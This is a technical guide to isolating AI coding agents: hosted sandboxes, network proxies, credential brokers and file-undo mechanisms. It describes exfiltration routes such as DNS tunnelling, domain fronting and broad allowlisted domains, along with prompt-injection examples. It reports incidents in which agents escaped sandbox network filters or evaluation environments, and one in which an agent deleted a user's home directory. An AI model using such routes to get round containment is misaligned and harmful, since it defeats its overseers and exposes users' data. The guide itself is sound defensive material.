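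Daytona has changed the most since the tests. On 11 June, the company announced that it was closing its production code because AI can now search public code for weaknesses (Daytona, 2026). Prasakis lists the product as using either a shared kernel or a microVM, so the results for its containers don't cover everything it now offers. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser that profiles companies in the field, the old public code remains available but Daytona no longer maintains it. People who run that code can still get new versions of runc through Docker, but they would have to remove privileged mode themselves. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that setting by reading the source, so outsiders can no longer check whether the current product uses it.

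The test programs for self-installed products are public. An operator can run the checks for kernel features and host details against the exact version and settings in use, which is more reliable than assuming that the May 2026 results still hold.

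## Running the code in a hosted sandbox

A hosted sandbox is an isolated environment that a company runs on its own machines and rents to customers over the internet. The user doesn't have to choose an engine such as Firecracker or gVisor or keep it up to date. But the user has to send code and data to the provider and usually can't inspect the settings that protect them.

### From the request to the end of the session

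Suppose the developer in the earlier example sends the cleanup job to a hosted sandbox. The harness can stay on the developer's computer and send commands to the sandbox, or the whole agent can run inside it. E2B publishes guides for running Claude Code, Codex and other agents inside its sandboxes.

The harness first sends a request with an access key, which the provider uses to identify whom to charge. *Sandboxes*, Modal's guide to a similar service, describes the next steps. Modal gives the sandbox an ID before assigning it any computing power. It then picks one of its machines, which sets aside memory and processor time and starts the sandbox from an image. Building an image at this point would make the user wait, so Modal recommends building it in advance. E2B calls its prepared images "templates". Some systems also keep a warm pool of sandboxes that are already running when a request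 arrives.

Once the sandbox is running, the harness uploads the project, runs commands and receives their output. According to E2B's *How long does a sandbox live?*, if the connection drops while a command is running, the harness can reconnect to that command. It should do so rather than run the command again, because a second run could, for example, add the same records to a database twice.

The sandbox stops when the harness ends it or when it reaches its time limit, which is five minutes by default on both E2B and Modal. Unless told otherwise, E2B then deletes the sandbox and everything in it, so the customer loses any work the harness hasn't downloaded. Customers can have E2B pause the sandbox instead, which saves its files and memory.

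As with Tracekit Box, the agent works on a copy of the project, so the developer's measurements are safe until they replace the original folder with the tidied copy.

### What moves to the provider, and the new risks

The malicious package in the example would find no SSH key in the sandbox, because the harness never uploaded one. It couldn't reach other computers on the developer's network either. If it exploited a kernel flaw and escaped, it would reach the provider's machine instead of the developer's.

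If the project folder contains a file of database passwords and the harness uploads the whole folder, the package's script can read the passwords. It can probably also send them to a stranger, because new E2B and Modal sandboxes can connect to the public internet by default, according to E2B's *Internet access* and Modal's *Networking and security*.

The provider may also hold data after the work is done. Modal keeps sandbox logs for one day on its free plan and 30 days on its Team plan. E2B keeps a paused sandbox until the customer deletes it. Pausing saves memory as well as files, so the saved data includes any password a program had loaded. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe to Resume?* that E2B's snapshots, which are reusable saved states, also remain until someone deletes them.

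E2B's *Security and compliance* explains that its managed sandboxes run on Google Cloud and rely on Google's standard encryption for stored data. E2B adds no encryption of its own. Modal lets customers supply their own encryption keys.

A rented sandbox may also run on the same hardware as other customers' code. E2B gives every sandbox its own Firecracker microVM and promises that customers never share a kernel, file system or memory. Its claim that one customer's code "cannot read or reach another's" is too strong, because a flaw in Firecracker or a leak through a shared processor could break the separation. Modal continuously runs programs that test its isolation, but they can find only the kinds of failure they were written to detect.

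A company that offers an agent to its own users also has to isolate those users from one another, and the sandbox provider can't tell them apart. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or hostile instructions from one user to the next.

The access key is a new secret to protect. Anyone who steals it could probably read the customer's work as well as run up a bill, because E2B's interface lets programs list a customer's sandboxes, connect to them and download files. The key should stay with the harness, outside the sandbox. E2B also lets customers set a spending limit, which caps the bill.

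### The terms of five services

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code for agents built on Amazon's cloud. Agent Sandbox, which Google launched in 2025, is open-source software for Kubernetes, so customers run it on their own cluster or a rented one.

| Service | Isolation | Outgoing connections by default | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Open to the internet | September and October 2026 |
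| Modal | gVisor or a virtual machine | Open to any public address | November 2026 |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | MicroVM | Depends on the network mode the customer picks | April 2026 |
| Agent Sandbox | gVisor or Kata Containers | Depends on the cluster's rules | October 2026 |

Modal calls its sandboxes "secure-by-default", meaning that nobody can connect to a new sandbox from outside and that the sandbox can't use the customer's other Modal resources. Customers worried about data theft still have to restrict outgoing connections, and both Modal and E2B let them do this. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* explains that the default rules depend on the customer's billing tier, so two customers running the same code may have different protection.

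Modal also chooses between gVisor and a virtual machine if the customer doesn't, so a customer who wants to be sure of getting a full guest kernel needs to request a virtual machine. Sandboxes with graphics processors can only use gVisor.

The prices in the next table come from E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, from Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* and from Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs agents' code in virtual machines.

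| Service | Longest session | What can persist | Hourly price | Checked (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 hour on the free plan, 24 on Pro; pausing resets the limit | Paused sandboxes and snapshots, until deletion | $0.050 per virtual processor, $0.016 per GiB of memory | Prices August, sessions October |
| Modal | 24 hours | Saved files for 30 days by default, saved memory for 7 | $0.071 per virtual processor, $0.024 per GiB of memory | Sessions November, prices December |
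| Vercel | 45 minutes on the free plan, 24 hours on paid plans | Stored files, for $0.08 per GB a month | $0.128 for active processor time, $0.042 per GB of memory | Prices March, sessions later |

These terms change quickly. In March, Vercel limited sessions on its paid plans to 5 hours, but it has since raised the limit to 24. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, an overview from February (manveerc, 2026), listed the lack of a microVM option as a weakness of Modal, but by November Modal offered virtual machines. The overview also reports that Azure uses Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual-machine software, for agent sandboxes.

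Agent Sandbox has no hourly price because the customer pays for the Kubernetes cluster it runs on. A program requests a sandbox by making a "claim", and the software can supply one from a warm pool of waiting sandboxes, which manveerc says reduces the wait to less than a second. The customer also pays for the waiting sandboxes and has to maintain the cluster. This may be little extra work for a team that already runs Kubernetes, but it would make little sense to start using Kubernetes only for Agent Sandbox.

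### Who is responsible for what

Modal publishes the clearest division of responsibility among these providers. The table combines Modal's division with the permissions that customers of a larger cloud, such as Amazon's, attach to a sandbox.

| Matter | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps the sandbox apart from the host and from other customers | Runs untrusted code only in the product designed for it, with limits on time and resources |
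| Updates | Patches the platform and the isolation engine | Patches the packages and images that run inside |
| Secrets | Stores the ones the customer hands over | Keeps them out of untrusted code, and replaces them regularly |
| Permissions | Enforces them | Grants only those the task needs |
| Network | Applies the rules | Decides what the rules are |
| Stored data | Keeps and deletes it according to published terms | Makes backups and checks that they work |

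Modal promises to patch critical flaws within 24 hours of a fix becoming available, high-severity ones within a week and medium ones within a month. With a flaw like Copy Fail, customers could be exposed for days before a fix is available, and Modal would still meet its deadline. A customer who uploads a two-year-old image also remains responsible for every flaw in it.

Modal and E2B each have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. E2B points out that SOC 2 "does not certify a product". The report is useful evidence about, for example, which employees can reach customers' data, but it doesn't prove that code can't escape from a microVM. E2B also commissions penetration tests, in which outsiders try to break in, and shares the results with people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

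E2B can also deploy its sandboxes in a customer's own Amazon or Google cloud account. Code, logs and snapshots then stay in that account, and the customer becomes responsible for its encryption, access rules and record-keeping. This requires an Enterprise plan, which costs at least $3,000 a month.

### Weaknesses in Amazon's AgentCore

A hosted service can leak data even if code never escapes its microVMs. AgentCore's Code Interpreter has three network modes: public, sandbox and VPC (where the customer controls the network). In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported that code in sandbox mode could still communicate with an outside attacker through DNS lookups, which programs use to find the network address for a name. Sandbox mode allowed these lookups, which could carry hidden data in both directions.

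An attacker who got hostile code into the interpreter, for example through injected instructions, could therefore control it from outside and extract data. The amount of data exposed depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* mentions permission to read everything in the account's S3 storage, which would make an otherwise narrow leak serious.

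BeyondTrust had told Amazon about the problem on 1 September 2025. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, Amazon reproduced it and released a fix on 1 November, then withdrew the fix. Amazon later decided the behaviour was intended. It changed its documentation to state that sandbox mode permits lookups, and recommended VPC mode to customers who want complete control over traffic. A spokesperson told CSO, a security publication, that sandbox mode needs lookups so code can use S3.

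That reasonably explains why the lookups were on, but it does little to justify the original description. A customer who picks a mode called "sandbox" to keep data in has no reason to suspect that the data can leave through a lookup.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found the network isolation incomplete. It reported a separate weakness in the metadata service, which gives software inside a microVM its settings and credentials. The service did not require session tokens, which make it harder for an attacker to trick a program into fetching those credentials. Gebala, a cloud architect, wrote that Amazon made a stricter version of the service the default from 14 February 2026 and had tightened sandbox mode by 7 April, when Unit 42 published its research. Gebala also warned that data could leak through lookups in VPC mode, so customers who switch to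 it still have to restrict lookups themselves.

Unit 42's companion article, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, describes how overly broad permissions in AgentCore could let an attacker gain further rights and steal data. A customer can prevent much of this by limiting permissions to the files and services the task needs.

### Questions to put to a provider

A provider's documentation may answer some of these questions. For the rest, it is worth getting a written answer before uploading anything confidential.

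- Which engine and version run my sandboxes, and can you change them without telling me?
- Do other customers' sandboxes run on the same processor, and how do you prevent leaks between them?
- What can a new sandbox contact if I change no settings? Does "no network" also block DNS lookups?
- Which credentials and permissions does a sandbox receive automatically?
- When does the deadline for fixing a flaw start, and what do you do if attackers are using a flaw that has no fix?
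- What remains after a session, including logs and saved memory, and how do I delete it?
- What happens to unsaved files when the time limit expires?
- What did your auditors and penetration testers examine, and may I read their reports?

A customer can check some of the answers directly, for example by trying to reach a forbidden site from a new sandbox, which takes a minute. E2B warns that a blocked connection may look successful from inside the sandbox, so the customer should check whether the site actually replies.

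### What 1,000 hours cost

Suppose ten developers each run an agent for 100 hours a month, in a sandbox with two virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory. At E2B's prices, one hour costs 2 × $0.0504 for the processors plus 4 × $0.0162 for the memory, or about $0.166. The team's 1,000 hours cost $166, and the Pro plan adds $150 a month, for a total of $316.

Modal's sandboxes cost three times the ordinary rates listed at the top of its price page. Its processor prices are per physical core, each equal to two virtual processors. At the sandbox rates, the same 1,000 hours cost $238, or $208 after the free plan's $30 monthly credit.

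For comparison, assume an ordinary cloud virtual machine of the same size costs $0.10 an hour. The team rents ten, one for each developer's agent. A month has about 730 hours.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Own virtual machines, off when idle | $100 |
| E2B, free plan | $166 |
| Modal, free plan | $208 |
| E2B, Pro plan | $316 |
| Own virtual machines, always on | $730 |

These totals leave out storage, network charges and staff time. If an engineer costs $80 an hour, the $216 difference between E2B's Pro plan and machines that are off when idle pays for 2.7 hours a month. Keeping ten machines patched, resetting them between tasks and making sure they switch off could easily take longer. Renting is probably cheaper for this team, even though the hourly price is higher.

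E2B charges for a running sandbox even while the agent waits for the model or its user, so pausing the sandbox during long waits saves money. Vercel charges for processor time only when the processor is active, but at its March prices, 4 GB of memory alone cost $0.17 an hour, slightly more than E2B charges for the same memory and two processors.

For a developer who needs 20 hours a month, E2B's free plan would cost $3.31, and the $100 credit for new customers would cover about the first 600 hours. At 100,000 hours a month, the $6,710 gap between E2B's Pro rates and the assumed machines would pay for 84 hours of engineering. Running the machines also becomes harder at that size because, as manveerc describes, the team has to deliver large images to hundreds of machines at once, set up their networks quickly and predict how many to keep warm. A team that keeps 500 machines ready and uses 100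 pays for five times as many as it needs, which would wipe out the saving.

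## Limiting network access and credentials

Isolation, whether hosted or local, does not control what code does with the data and keys it receives. Even in a virtual machine with no security flaws, code can send out every file it was given and use every key it holds. Nobody can take back a disclosed secret, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. Network limits restrict where data can go, and careful handling of credentials leaves less to steal and limits what the agent can do to other systems.

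### Starting with no network

The safest starting point is no network access. Many tasks need it only while installing packages. In Codex's cloud service, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then starts without any unless the user allows it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A malicious package can still act during setup, so secrets should not be present then either.

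If the agent needs the network later, its requests should go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the code's behalf. For containers, Anthropic recommends keeping `--network none`, running the proxy on the host and mounting the proxy's Unix socket, a file through which programs on the same machine exchange data. On a Linux host, the hardened Docker command from earlier would need these additions:

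```bash
options+=(
  --mount type=bind,src=/run/agent-proxy,dst=/run/agent-proxy
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128
)
docker run "${options[@]}" project-tools:1.4 sh -c '
  socat TCP-LISTEN:3128,bind=127.0.0.1,fork \
        UNIX-CONNECT:/run/agent-proxy/proxy.sock &
  sleep 1
  python tidy.py'
```

The `HTTPS_PROXY` variable directs programs' requests to a local port, and `socat`, which the image must include, forwards them to the socket. Unlike the Docker socket, this socket gives access only to the proxy.

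Some programs ignore the variable, including the `fetch` function in Node.js by default. In this container they fail to connect, because there is no other route out. In a container with an ordinary network connection they would bypass the proxy, so setting the variable alone does not force programs to use it. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict security rules, uses a test environment with a firewall that rejects any traffic from the agent's user that does not go through the proxy.

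### Adding destinations

The proxy should refuse every site that is not on a list. A Python project that only installs packages needs two, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, plus the model's service if the agent itself runs in the sandbox. Ready-made lists are much longer. *Permission Denied* uses one with 205 domains, adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. OpenAI's optional list for Codex has about 70, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. These lists save some trial and error, but starting with a short list and adding needed sites when commands fail is safer and usually takes little time.

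Sandboxes also differ in how they handle sites that are not on the list. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list and prompts the user about each new site. According to Anthropic, the mode that skips permission prompts allows every site unless the user has set `strictAllowlist` or an administrator has locked the list. Tracekit Box, the open-source microVM system described earlier, holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides whether to allow it, and nothing inside the microVM can give that approval.

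A proxy on the host can usually reach everything the host can, including an office database or, on a cloud machine, the metadata service that supplies credentials. It therefore has to refuse internal addresses even when the site's name is on the allowlist, because the owner of a domain can point its name at any address. Ghosh describes how Tracekit Box looks up the name once, checks the address and connects to that same address. If it looked up the name again before connecting, the domain's owner could return a different address.

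Claude Code's proxy also blocks hostnames that resolve only to the user's own machine or the metadata service. It still connects to permitted hostnames on a private office network, and this check doesn't cover connections made directly to an IP address. On many cloud machines, the host's network settings don't include its public address, so Tracekit Box can't detect that address and the operator has to block it by hand.

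The proxy should log every request, including refused ones, and the log should be kept where the sandbox can't alter it. For encrypted traffic, the log normally shows the site but not the content. That is enough to reveal, for example, that an agent contacted a file-sharing site when its task was to tidy a folder. Of the local microVM tools that Prasakis compared, only Docker Sandboxes shows users such a log.

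### Why a list of permitted sites is coarse

A rule that permits `github.com` permits every account on GitHub. A malicious package can contain its author's GitHub key and upload the project to the author's account, while the proxy detects only a connection to a permitted site. Docker and Anthropic both warn that data can leave through such broad domains. Some permitted sites also forward requests to other sites. Go's package service, for example, fetches code from whatever site a package's name specifies, and Ghosh warns that an agent can therefore use it to send data to a domain it chooses.

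Limiting the types of request an agent can make helps somewhat. Codex's cloud service can restrict the agent to types that normally only retrieve data, such as GET. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report with hidden instructions to run a script that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. The restriction would block the script's request because it uses POST, a type for sending data. However, a GET request can still carry data in its web address.

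A proxy that does not decrypt traffic leaves another gap, because it has to rely on the site name that the program gives it. If a hosting service runs many sites, a program may be able to name a permitted site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect this, but it needs its own certificate installed in the sandbox, and programs that accept only particular certificates will stop working.

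Name lookups can carry data too, as BeyondTrust showed with AgentCore. When a computer looks up the address of `abc123.example.com`, the query eventually reaches the name server for `example.com`, whose owner can read the `abc123`. Code can put a piece of a stolen file in that part of the name. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had used lookups to reach an outside chatbot, because the network filter did not cover lookups.

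The solution is to make no lookups inside the sandbox and let the proxy look up only permitted names. The container above works this way if its proxy checks the list before looking up a name, because the lookup itself lets the data out even if the proxy then refuses the connection.

### GoEx's key store

Even a well-chosen list leaves some routes open, so it is better to keep keys out of the sandbox. In practice, keys tend to end up in many places. Maiti reports that an audit of agents at a healthcare technology company found keys in shell start-up files, project `.env` files and settings files that any user on the machine could read.

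GoEx, a 2024 system from Patil and colleagues, was an early attempt to control access to credentials. It stores keys on the user's device in a "Secret Intelligent Vault", which looks them up by service name and releases only those a task needs. The design also includes symbolic credentials, dummy keys that replace the real ones in the prompt so that a model running on another company's servers never receives the user's secrets.

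GoEx can expose credentials to the generated code. To send a Slack message, it mounts the file with the real key in the container where the code runs, so a malicious package in that container could read the key.

GoEx's method of choosing keys is also weak. Patil and colleagues write that it does "a simple sub-string check of the prompt", meaning that it searches the user's request for the names of services. If the vault has a key under the name "bank", GoEx could release it along with the Slack key when the user writes "Tell Sam on Slack that I'm at the bank". It would release neither key for "Tell the team I'm late", because that request names neither service. Even when a match is correct, GoEx releases the whole key, although the task may need only a fraction of its permissions.

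Developers can replace this check with their own. Patil and colleagues note that a language model could handle a wider range of requests, while permissions a person works out in advance are more secure. They leave combining the two as an open problem.

### Brokers that add the key outside the sandbox

Newer designs keep the real key away from the code as well as the model. A broker, usually part of the proxy, adds the key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. Tracekit Box handles a GitHub token as follows:

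1. The developer gives the token to a program on the host and names `api.github.com` as the only site that may receive it.
2. Inside the microVM, the variable that would normally hold the token contains a random placeholder.
3. When code sends the placeholder to `api.github.com` in the usual login field, the proxy decrypts the request and substitutes the real token.
4. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request.
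5. The proxy removes the token from GitHub's reply, in case the reply repeats it.

Docker Sandboxes also gives the code a placeholder credential. According to Docker's *Credentials*, its proxy overwrites the login field in matching requests. This should stop a malicious package from using its author's key there.

Claude Code offers a similar feature, but it protects only the credentials the user lists and needs an experimental option that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If the user doesn't specify which sites may receive a key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any permitted site. On Linux, the user can hide just the key in a settings file by giving a pattern that matches it. If nothing in the file matches the pattern, commands can by default read the real file.

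A broker holds every key, so a flaw in it can be serious. Automated testing of Tracekit Box found nine flaws, all now fixed. One could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the log showed the right one. Ghosh has not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a broker with four properties that a user can test from inside the sandbox, preferably with a disposable key. They include these three:

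- The code can't find the key in its environment variables, in the usual credential files or in the requests it prepares.
- The broker adds the key only for the intended site. A request to an echo service, which returns whatever it receives, should come back without the key.
- The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own, so the metadata service provides no credentials.

A broker prevents code from reading a key but still lets it use the key, so an agent that passes these tests can still do harm. If a token can delete repositories, hostile code can send a deletion request through the broker. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose giving the agent permission for a narrow action instead. Their broker accepts only requests in a set form and carries out remote SSH commands itself. They have built a prototype but report only a plan for evaluating it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the broker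 checks each request against a policy before adding the key.

### Narrow keys and separate accounts

The service that issued a key enforces the key's permissions, so they hold even if the broker fails. A key for one task should allow only the operations that task needs and expire when the task should be finished. Narrow permissions matter more than expiry, because expiry prevents use weeks later but a script can do damage in seconds.

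Some keys have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives the example of a key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service. The generated code can read this key but can use it only to make that connection. The application's main key, which has wider permissions, stays outside the sandbox.

Test and production systems should have separate accounts with different keys. An agent that holds only a test key can't delete live data by mistaking one system for the other. The company mentioned earlier would not have lost its live database if its agent had been unable to use production credentials. Network rules are a poor substitute because a cloud provider often manages both systems through the same web address.

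### Independent layers and monitoring

In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI models under evaluation got beyond a restricted research environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded with plans for tighter network and access limits, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring. The lesson is that a sandbox needs several layers of network limits that don't all depend on the same software.

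Two lists in one proxy provide only one layer of protection, because a single flaw can bypass both. For cloud machines, Anthropic suggests a private network with no direct internet connection and a firewall that permits traffic only to the proxy. The firewall still limits where code can connect if it escapes its container, and the narrow permissions of each key limit the damage if the proxy fails.

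Monitoring can catch what these limits miss. OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. A placeholder credential sent to the wrong site is a strong warning sign, because ordinary software has little reason to send it there. A single refused connection is weaker evidence, because it often means only that the allowlist lacks an entry.

Monitoring is better at limiting an ongoing attack than at preventing a leak, because detection is usually slower than theft. Tracekit Box, for example, can pause or stop a microVM automatically, but after the first minute this can take about 15 seconds, which is long enough to send out a key.

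### Example: fixing a bug and opening a pull request

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a reported bug in a Python project on GitHub and open a pull request, which proposes the change for others to review. With the developer's own token, the agent could change every repository the developer can, which is far more access than the task needs. Ghosh splits this kind of work into three jobs, so that no code from the agent or the project runs alongside a token that can change the repository. The table adds the network access each job needs.

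| Job | What runs | Network | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | The agent and the project's code | The model's service and the package registry | The model key, added by a broker outside the sandbox |
| Test the fix | The project's code with the fix | None, if the image contains the packages | None |
| Open the pull request | A fixed script, with no code from the project | GitHub | A token for this repository that can push a branch and open a pull request |

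The harness downloads the code and the bug report before the agent starts, so the agent needs no access to GitHub. If the agent follows hidden instructions in the report and tries to send the latest commit to an outside server, the proxy refuses the connection. Hostile code could still use the model key through the broker and run up a bill, so that key needs a spending limit.

The token in the last job should expire within an hour or so and should not be able to change the repository's settings. Permission to push usually covers every branch and may also allow merging, so the repository needs a rule that a person must approve changes to the main branch. The script should also reject fixes that change files in `.github/workflows`, because GitHub can run those files automatically after a push, sometimes with access to the repository's secrets. Tracekit Box refuses such changes unless the user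 explicitly allows them.

A person should read the fix before the last job starts. In a public repository, anyone can read a pull request as soon as it opens. If the agent has copied a password into the code, closing the request won't make the password secret again.

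## Undoing changes to files

Deleting a file, unlike leaking a password, can be fully undone if an intact copy exists. Undo methods differ in which files they copy, when they copy them and whether the agent's code can reach the copies. Git and the checkpoints in coding tools cover some of a project's files, while file-system snapshots and staging can cover much more of the disk.

### Git

Git is the version-control program that most developers use. A commit saves the current state of selected files in a hidden folder called `.git`, and `git restore` can bring a committed file back from there, even if an agent has deleted it.

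The measurements in the earlier example might be harder to restore, because developers often exclude large data files and secrets from Git by listing them in a file called `.gitignore`. Git also doesn't save anything outside the project's repository or any work since the last commit. Zhong and colleagues add that an agent can delete or overwrite the history itself, because `.git` is an ordinary folder.

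A developer can close most of these gaps before starting an agent:

```bash
git status --short --ignored       # see what Git leaves out
git add -A
git commit -m "before agent session"
git push backup HEAD               # a copy on another machine
```

The first command marks ignored files with `!!`. Those files need an ordinary copy somewhere the agent can't write. `backup` is a remote repository that the agent has no credentials for, since an agent that can push to a repository may also be able to delete its branches.

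Using Git to track every file an agent can access would be slow, because Git has to scan the whole folder tree to find changes, then hash each changed file and store a separate copy.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Many coding tools save their own checkpoints. Claude Code creates one at each user prompt, and the user can return to it with `/rewind`. It saves a copy of each file before its editing functions change it. Anthropic states that checkpoints do not cover files that shell commands modify. If the agent deletes `old_runs` with `rm -r`, `/rewind` won't restore the measurements.

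The command also doesn't undo edits made by most subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and it skips symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes these copies about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Other tools use a "shadow" repository, a second Git repository where they save the whole project without changing the developer's own history. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves a snapshot this way after every file edit and command. According to Wu and colleagues, these snapshots include files that the project's own repository doesn't track. Cline could therefore recover measurements from files that Git ignores, but its snapshots may also contain passwords from such files.

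A workspace checkpoint generally leaves out files elsewhere on the disk, installed system software and running services, so the claim in Cline's documentation that "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" is too strong.

Gemini CLI also has a shadow repository, but the user has to turn it on. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the tool saves the project when the user approves a file-writing function, such as `write_file` or `replace`. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves before running file-writing functions and shell commands that it recognises as destructive. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that checkpoints have been off by default since version 2, because most users never restore anything and the saved copies take up space.

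Cursor describes its checkpoints as automatic records of the agent's changes, separate from Git. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*, the current version creates them at each prompt when the agent changes code. The forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* explains that sessions with cloud or background agents deliberately have no restore button.

| Tool | On by default | When it saves | Can it undo damage by a shell command? | Source |
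|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | At each user prompt | No, unless its editing functions had also changed the file | Anthropic |
| Cline | Yes | After each file edit and each command | Yes, inside the workspace | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | No | Before an approved file-writing function | Yes, if an earlier snapshot holds the file | Google |
| Cursor | Yes | At each prompt, when the agent changes code | Unclear | Cursor |
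| Hermes | No | Before file-writing functions and recognised destructive commands | Yes, if an earlier snapshot holds the file; it leaves out files over 10 MB | Wu and colleagues |

A tool can restore a file after a shell command even if the command did not trigger a snapshot. Gemini CLI's snapshots contain the whole project, so the latest one may still include a file that `rm` later deleted. It won't include anything the developer added after the snapshot was taken.

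The easiest way to check whether a tool can undo shell commands is to create a disposable file, ask the agent to delete it with a shell command, and then restore the checkpoint. The agent must not have edited the file earlier in the session, because Claude Code would restore an edited file from its saved copy, making its checkpoints seem to cover shell deletions when they don't. The test also reveals checkpoints that never worked. Tabnine, which sells a coding agent with a similar design, warns that its checkpoints fail silently if the computer doesn't have Git.

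Gemini CLI and Hermes keep their shadow repositories in the user's home folder. The copies survive if the agent deletes the project, but some agents have deleted the home folder, which destroys both the project and the copies.

Restoring files can also leave the agent with false information about them. The `/undo` command in Docker's coding agent, for example, restores files but not the conversation. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the earlier files but not the earlier conversation, the agent may release the infected version as verified. Cline and Claude Code let the user restore both together, which is the safer choice after a serious mistake.

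A few products save more than files. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists project files, the conversation and connected databases among the things a checkpoint saves. Replit can save all three because it hosts the whole development environment.

### Reverse commands and saved versions in GoEx

GoEx, the 2024 system that lets people judge an agent's actions after they run, can undo changes to files in two ways. The language model can write a command that should reverse the original one, or GoEx can use Git to save a version before the change.

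The reverse command needs a test because the model may write it incorrectly. GoEx, by Patil and colleagues, mounts the folder read-only in a container and copies its contents there. It then runs the action and the reverse command on the copy, in that order, and compares the result with the original. The model also writes the test, which may check only the names of the files or compare their full contents.

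Suppose the agent replaces "colour" with "color" throughout a report, and the model proposes the opposite replacement as the undo. If the report already contained "color" in a quotation, the undo changes that too. A test that compares only file names would miss this error, so it needs to compare the contents. No command can undo a deletion unless someone has kept the data, because `rm data.csv` doesn't contain what was in the file.

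Even a thorough test shows only that the reverse command worked on that copy, and the result may differ if the developer edits the folder before the undo runs. Models can also do more damage while trying to repair a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error.

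Git gives a much stronger guarantee, because it restores the exact contents it saved and doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The guarantee covers only what Git saved, so GoEx restricts its file operations to a folder inside a Git repository. Saved versions of large folders take a lot of space, so GoEx may switch to Git LFS, an extension for large files, when a folder exceeds a size limit (200 MB by default).

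The main advantage of reverse commands is that they take up less space, but for ordinary projects the saving is hardly worth the risk. A more thorough solution would use the records that some file systems keep of every change, but Patil and colleagues left this for future work.

### Snapshots and overlays

Some file systems use copy-on-write to take a snapshot of a whole folder tree almost instantly. A new snapshot shares the live files' disk blocks instead of copying them. If a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to a fresh block and keeps the old one for the snapshot. A snapshot therefore takes up little space at first, and more as the live files change.

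ZFS and Btrfs, two file systems available on Linux, work this way. A snapshot includes files that Git ignores, so it would have saved the measurements no matter which command deleted them. But it covers only the part of the disk the user chose beforehand, and it doesn't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's. If the developer wrote a letter while the agent was working, rolling back the whole file system would also remove the letter. Copying only the lost files out of the snapshot avoids this. Developers whose disks use another format, such as Ext4, have to move their data to a new file system first.

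An overlay works on top of an existing file system. Linux's version, OverlayFS, puts a writable upper folder over a read-only lower one, like the layers of a Docker container. If the project is the lower folder, the agent's first write to a file copies that file to the upper folder, and a deletion leaves only a marker there. To undo the whole session, the developer discards the upper folder.

OverlayFS is less suitable for undoing a single command, because the upper folder holds only the combined result of everything the agent has done. To keep the earlier states, the user has to freeze the upper folder after each command and put a new one on top, which slows down every search for a file. Renaming a file also takes extra time and disk space, because OverlayFS copies the whole file to the upper folder under its new name, even though the contents haven't changed.

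### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to avoid these problems. It sits on top of the computer's entire file system, so it also catches changes outside the project. The agent's commands can access the disk only through YoloFS and can't reach the real files directly.

YoloFS separates a file's path from its contents by keeping three things:

- a file store, which holds the contents of new and changed files under plain numbers;
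- a map in memory, called the override tree, which records where the contents for each changed path are;
- a journal on disk, which records every change to the map in order.

A path in the map can point to a numbered file in the store, to a file in its original place on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted the file. If a path isn't in the map, YoloFS shows the real file.

Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt` and a 20 GB file called `results.csv`. The agent adds a line to `notes.txt` and renames `results.csv` to `old.csv`. The user dislikes the changes and aborts.

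| Step | Map afterwards | Journal | Real folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Empty | `notes.txt`, `results.csv` |
| Write to `notes.txt` | `notes.txt` → stored file 1 | Adds "stage `notes.txt` as file 1" | Unchanged |
| Rename `results.csv` | Adds `old.csv` → the real `results.csv`, and `results.csv` → nothing | Adds "rename `results.csv` to `old.csv`" | Unchanged |
| Abort | Empty | Empty | Unchanged |

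When the agent writes to `notes.txt`, YoloFS copies the file into its store, and the agent edits the copy. The rename changes only the map, so it is immediate, whereas OverlayFS would copy all 20 GB. Before the abort, the agent sees the new line in `notes.txt` and a file called `old.csv`. The abort clears the map, the store and the journal. The real files need no repair because they never changed.

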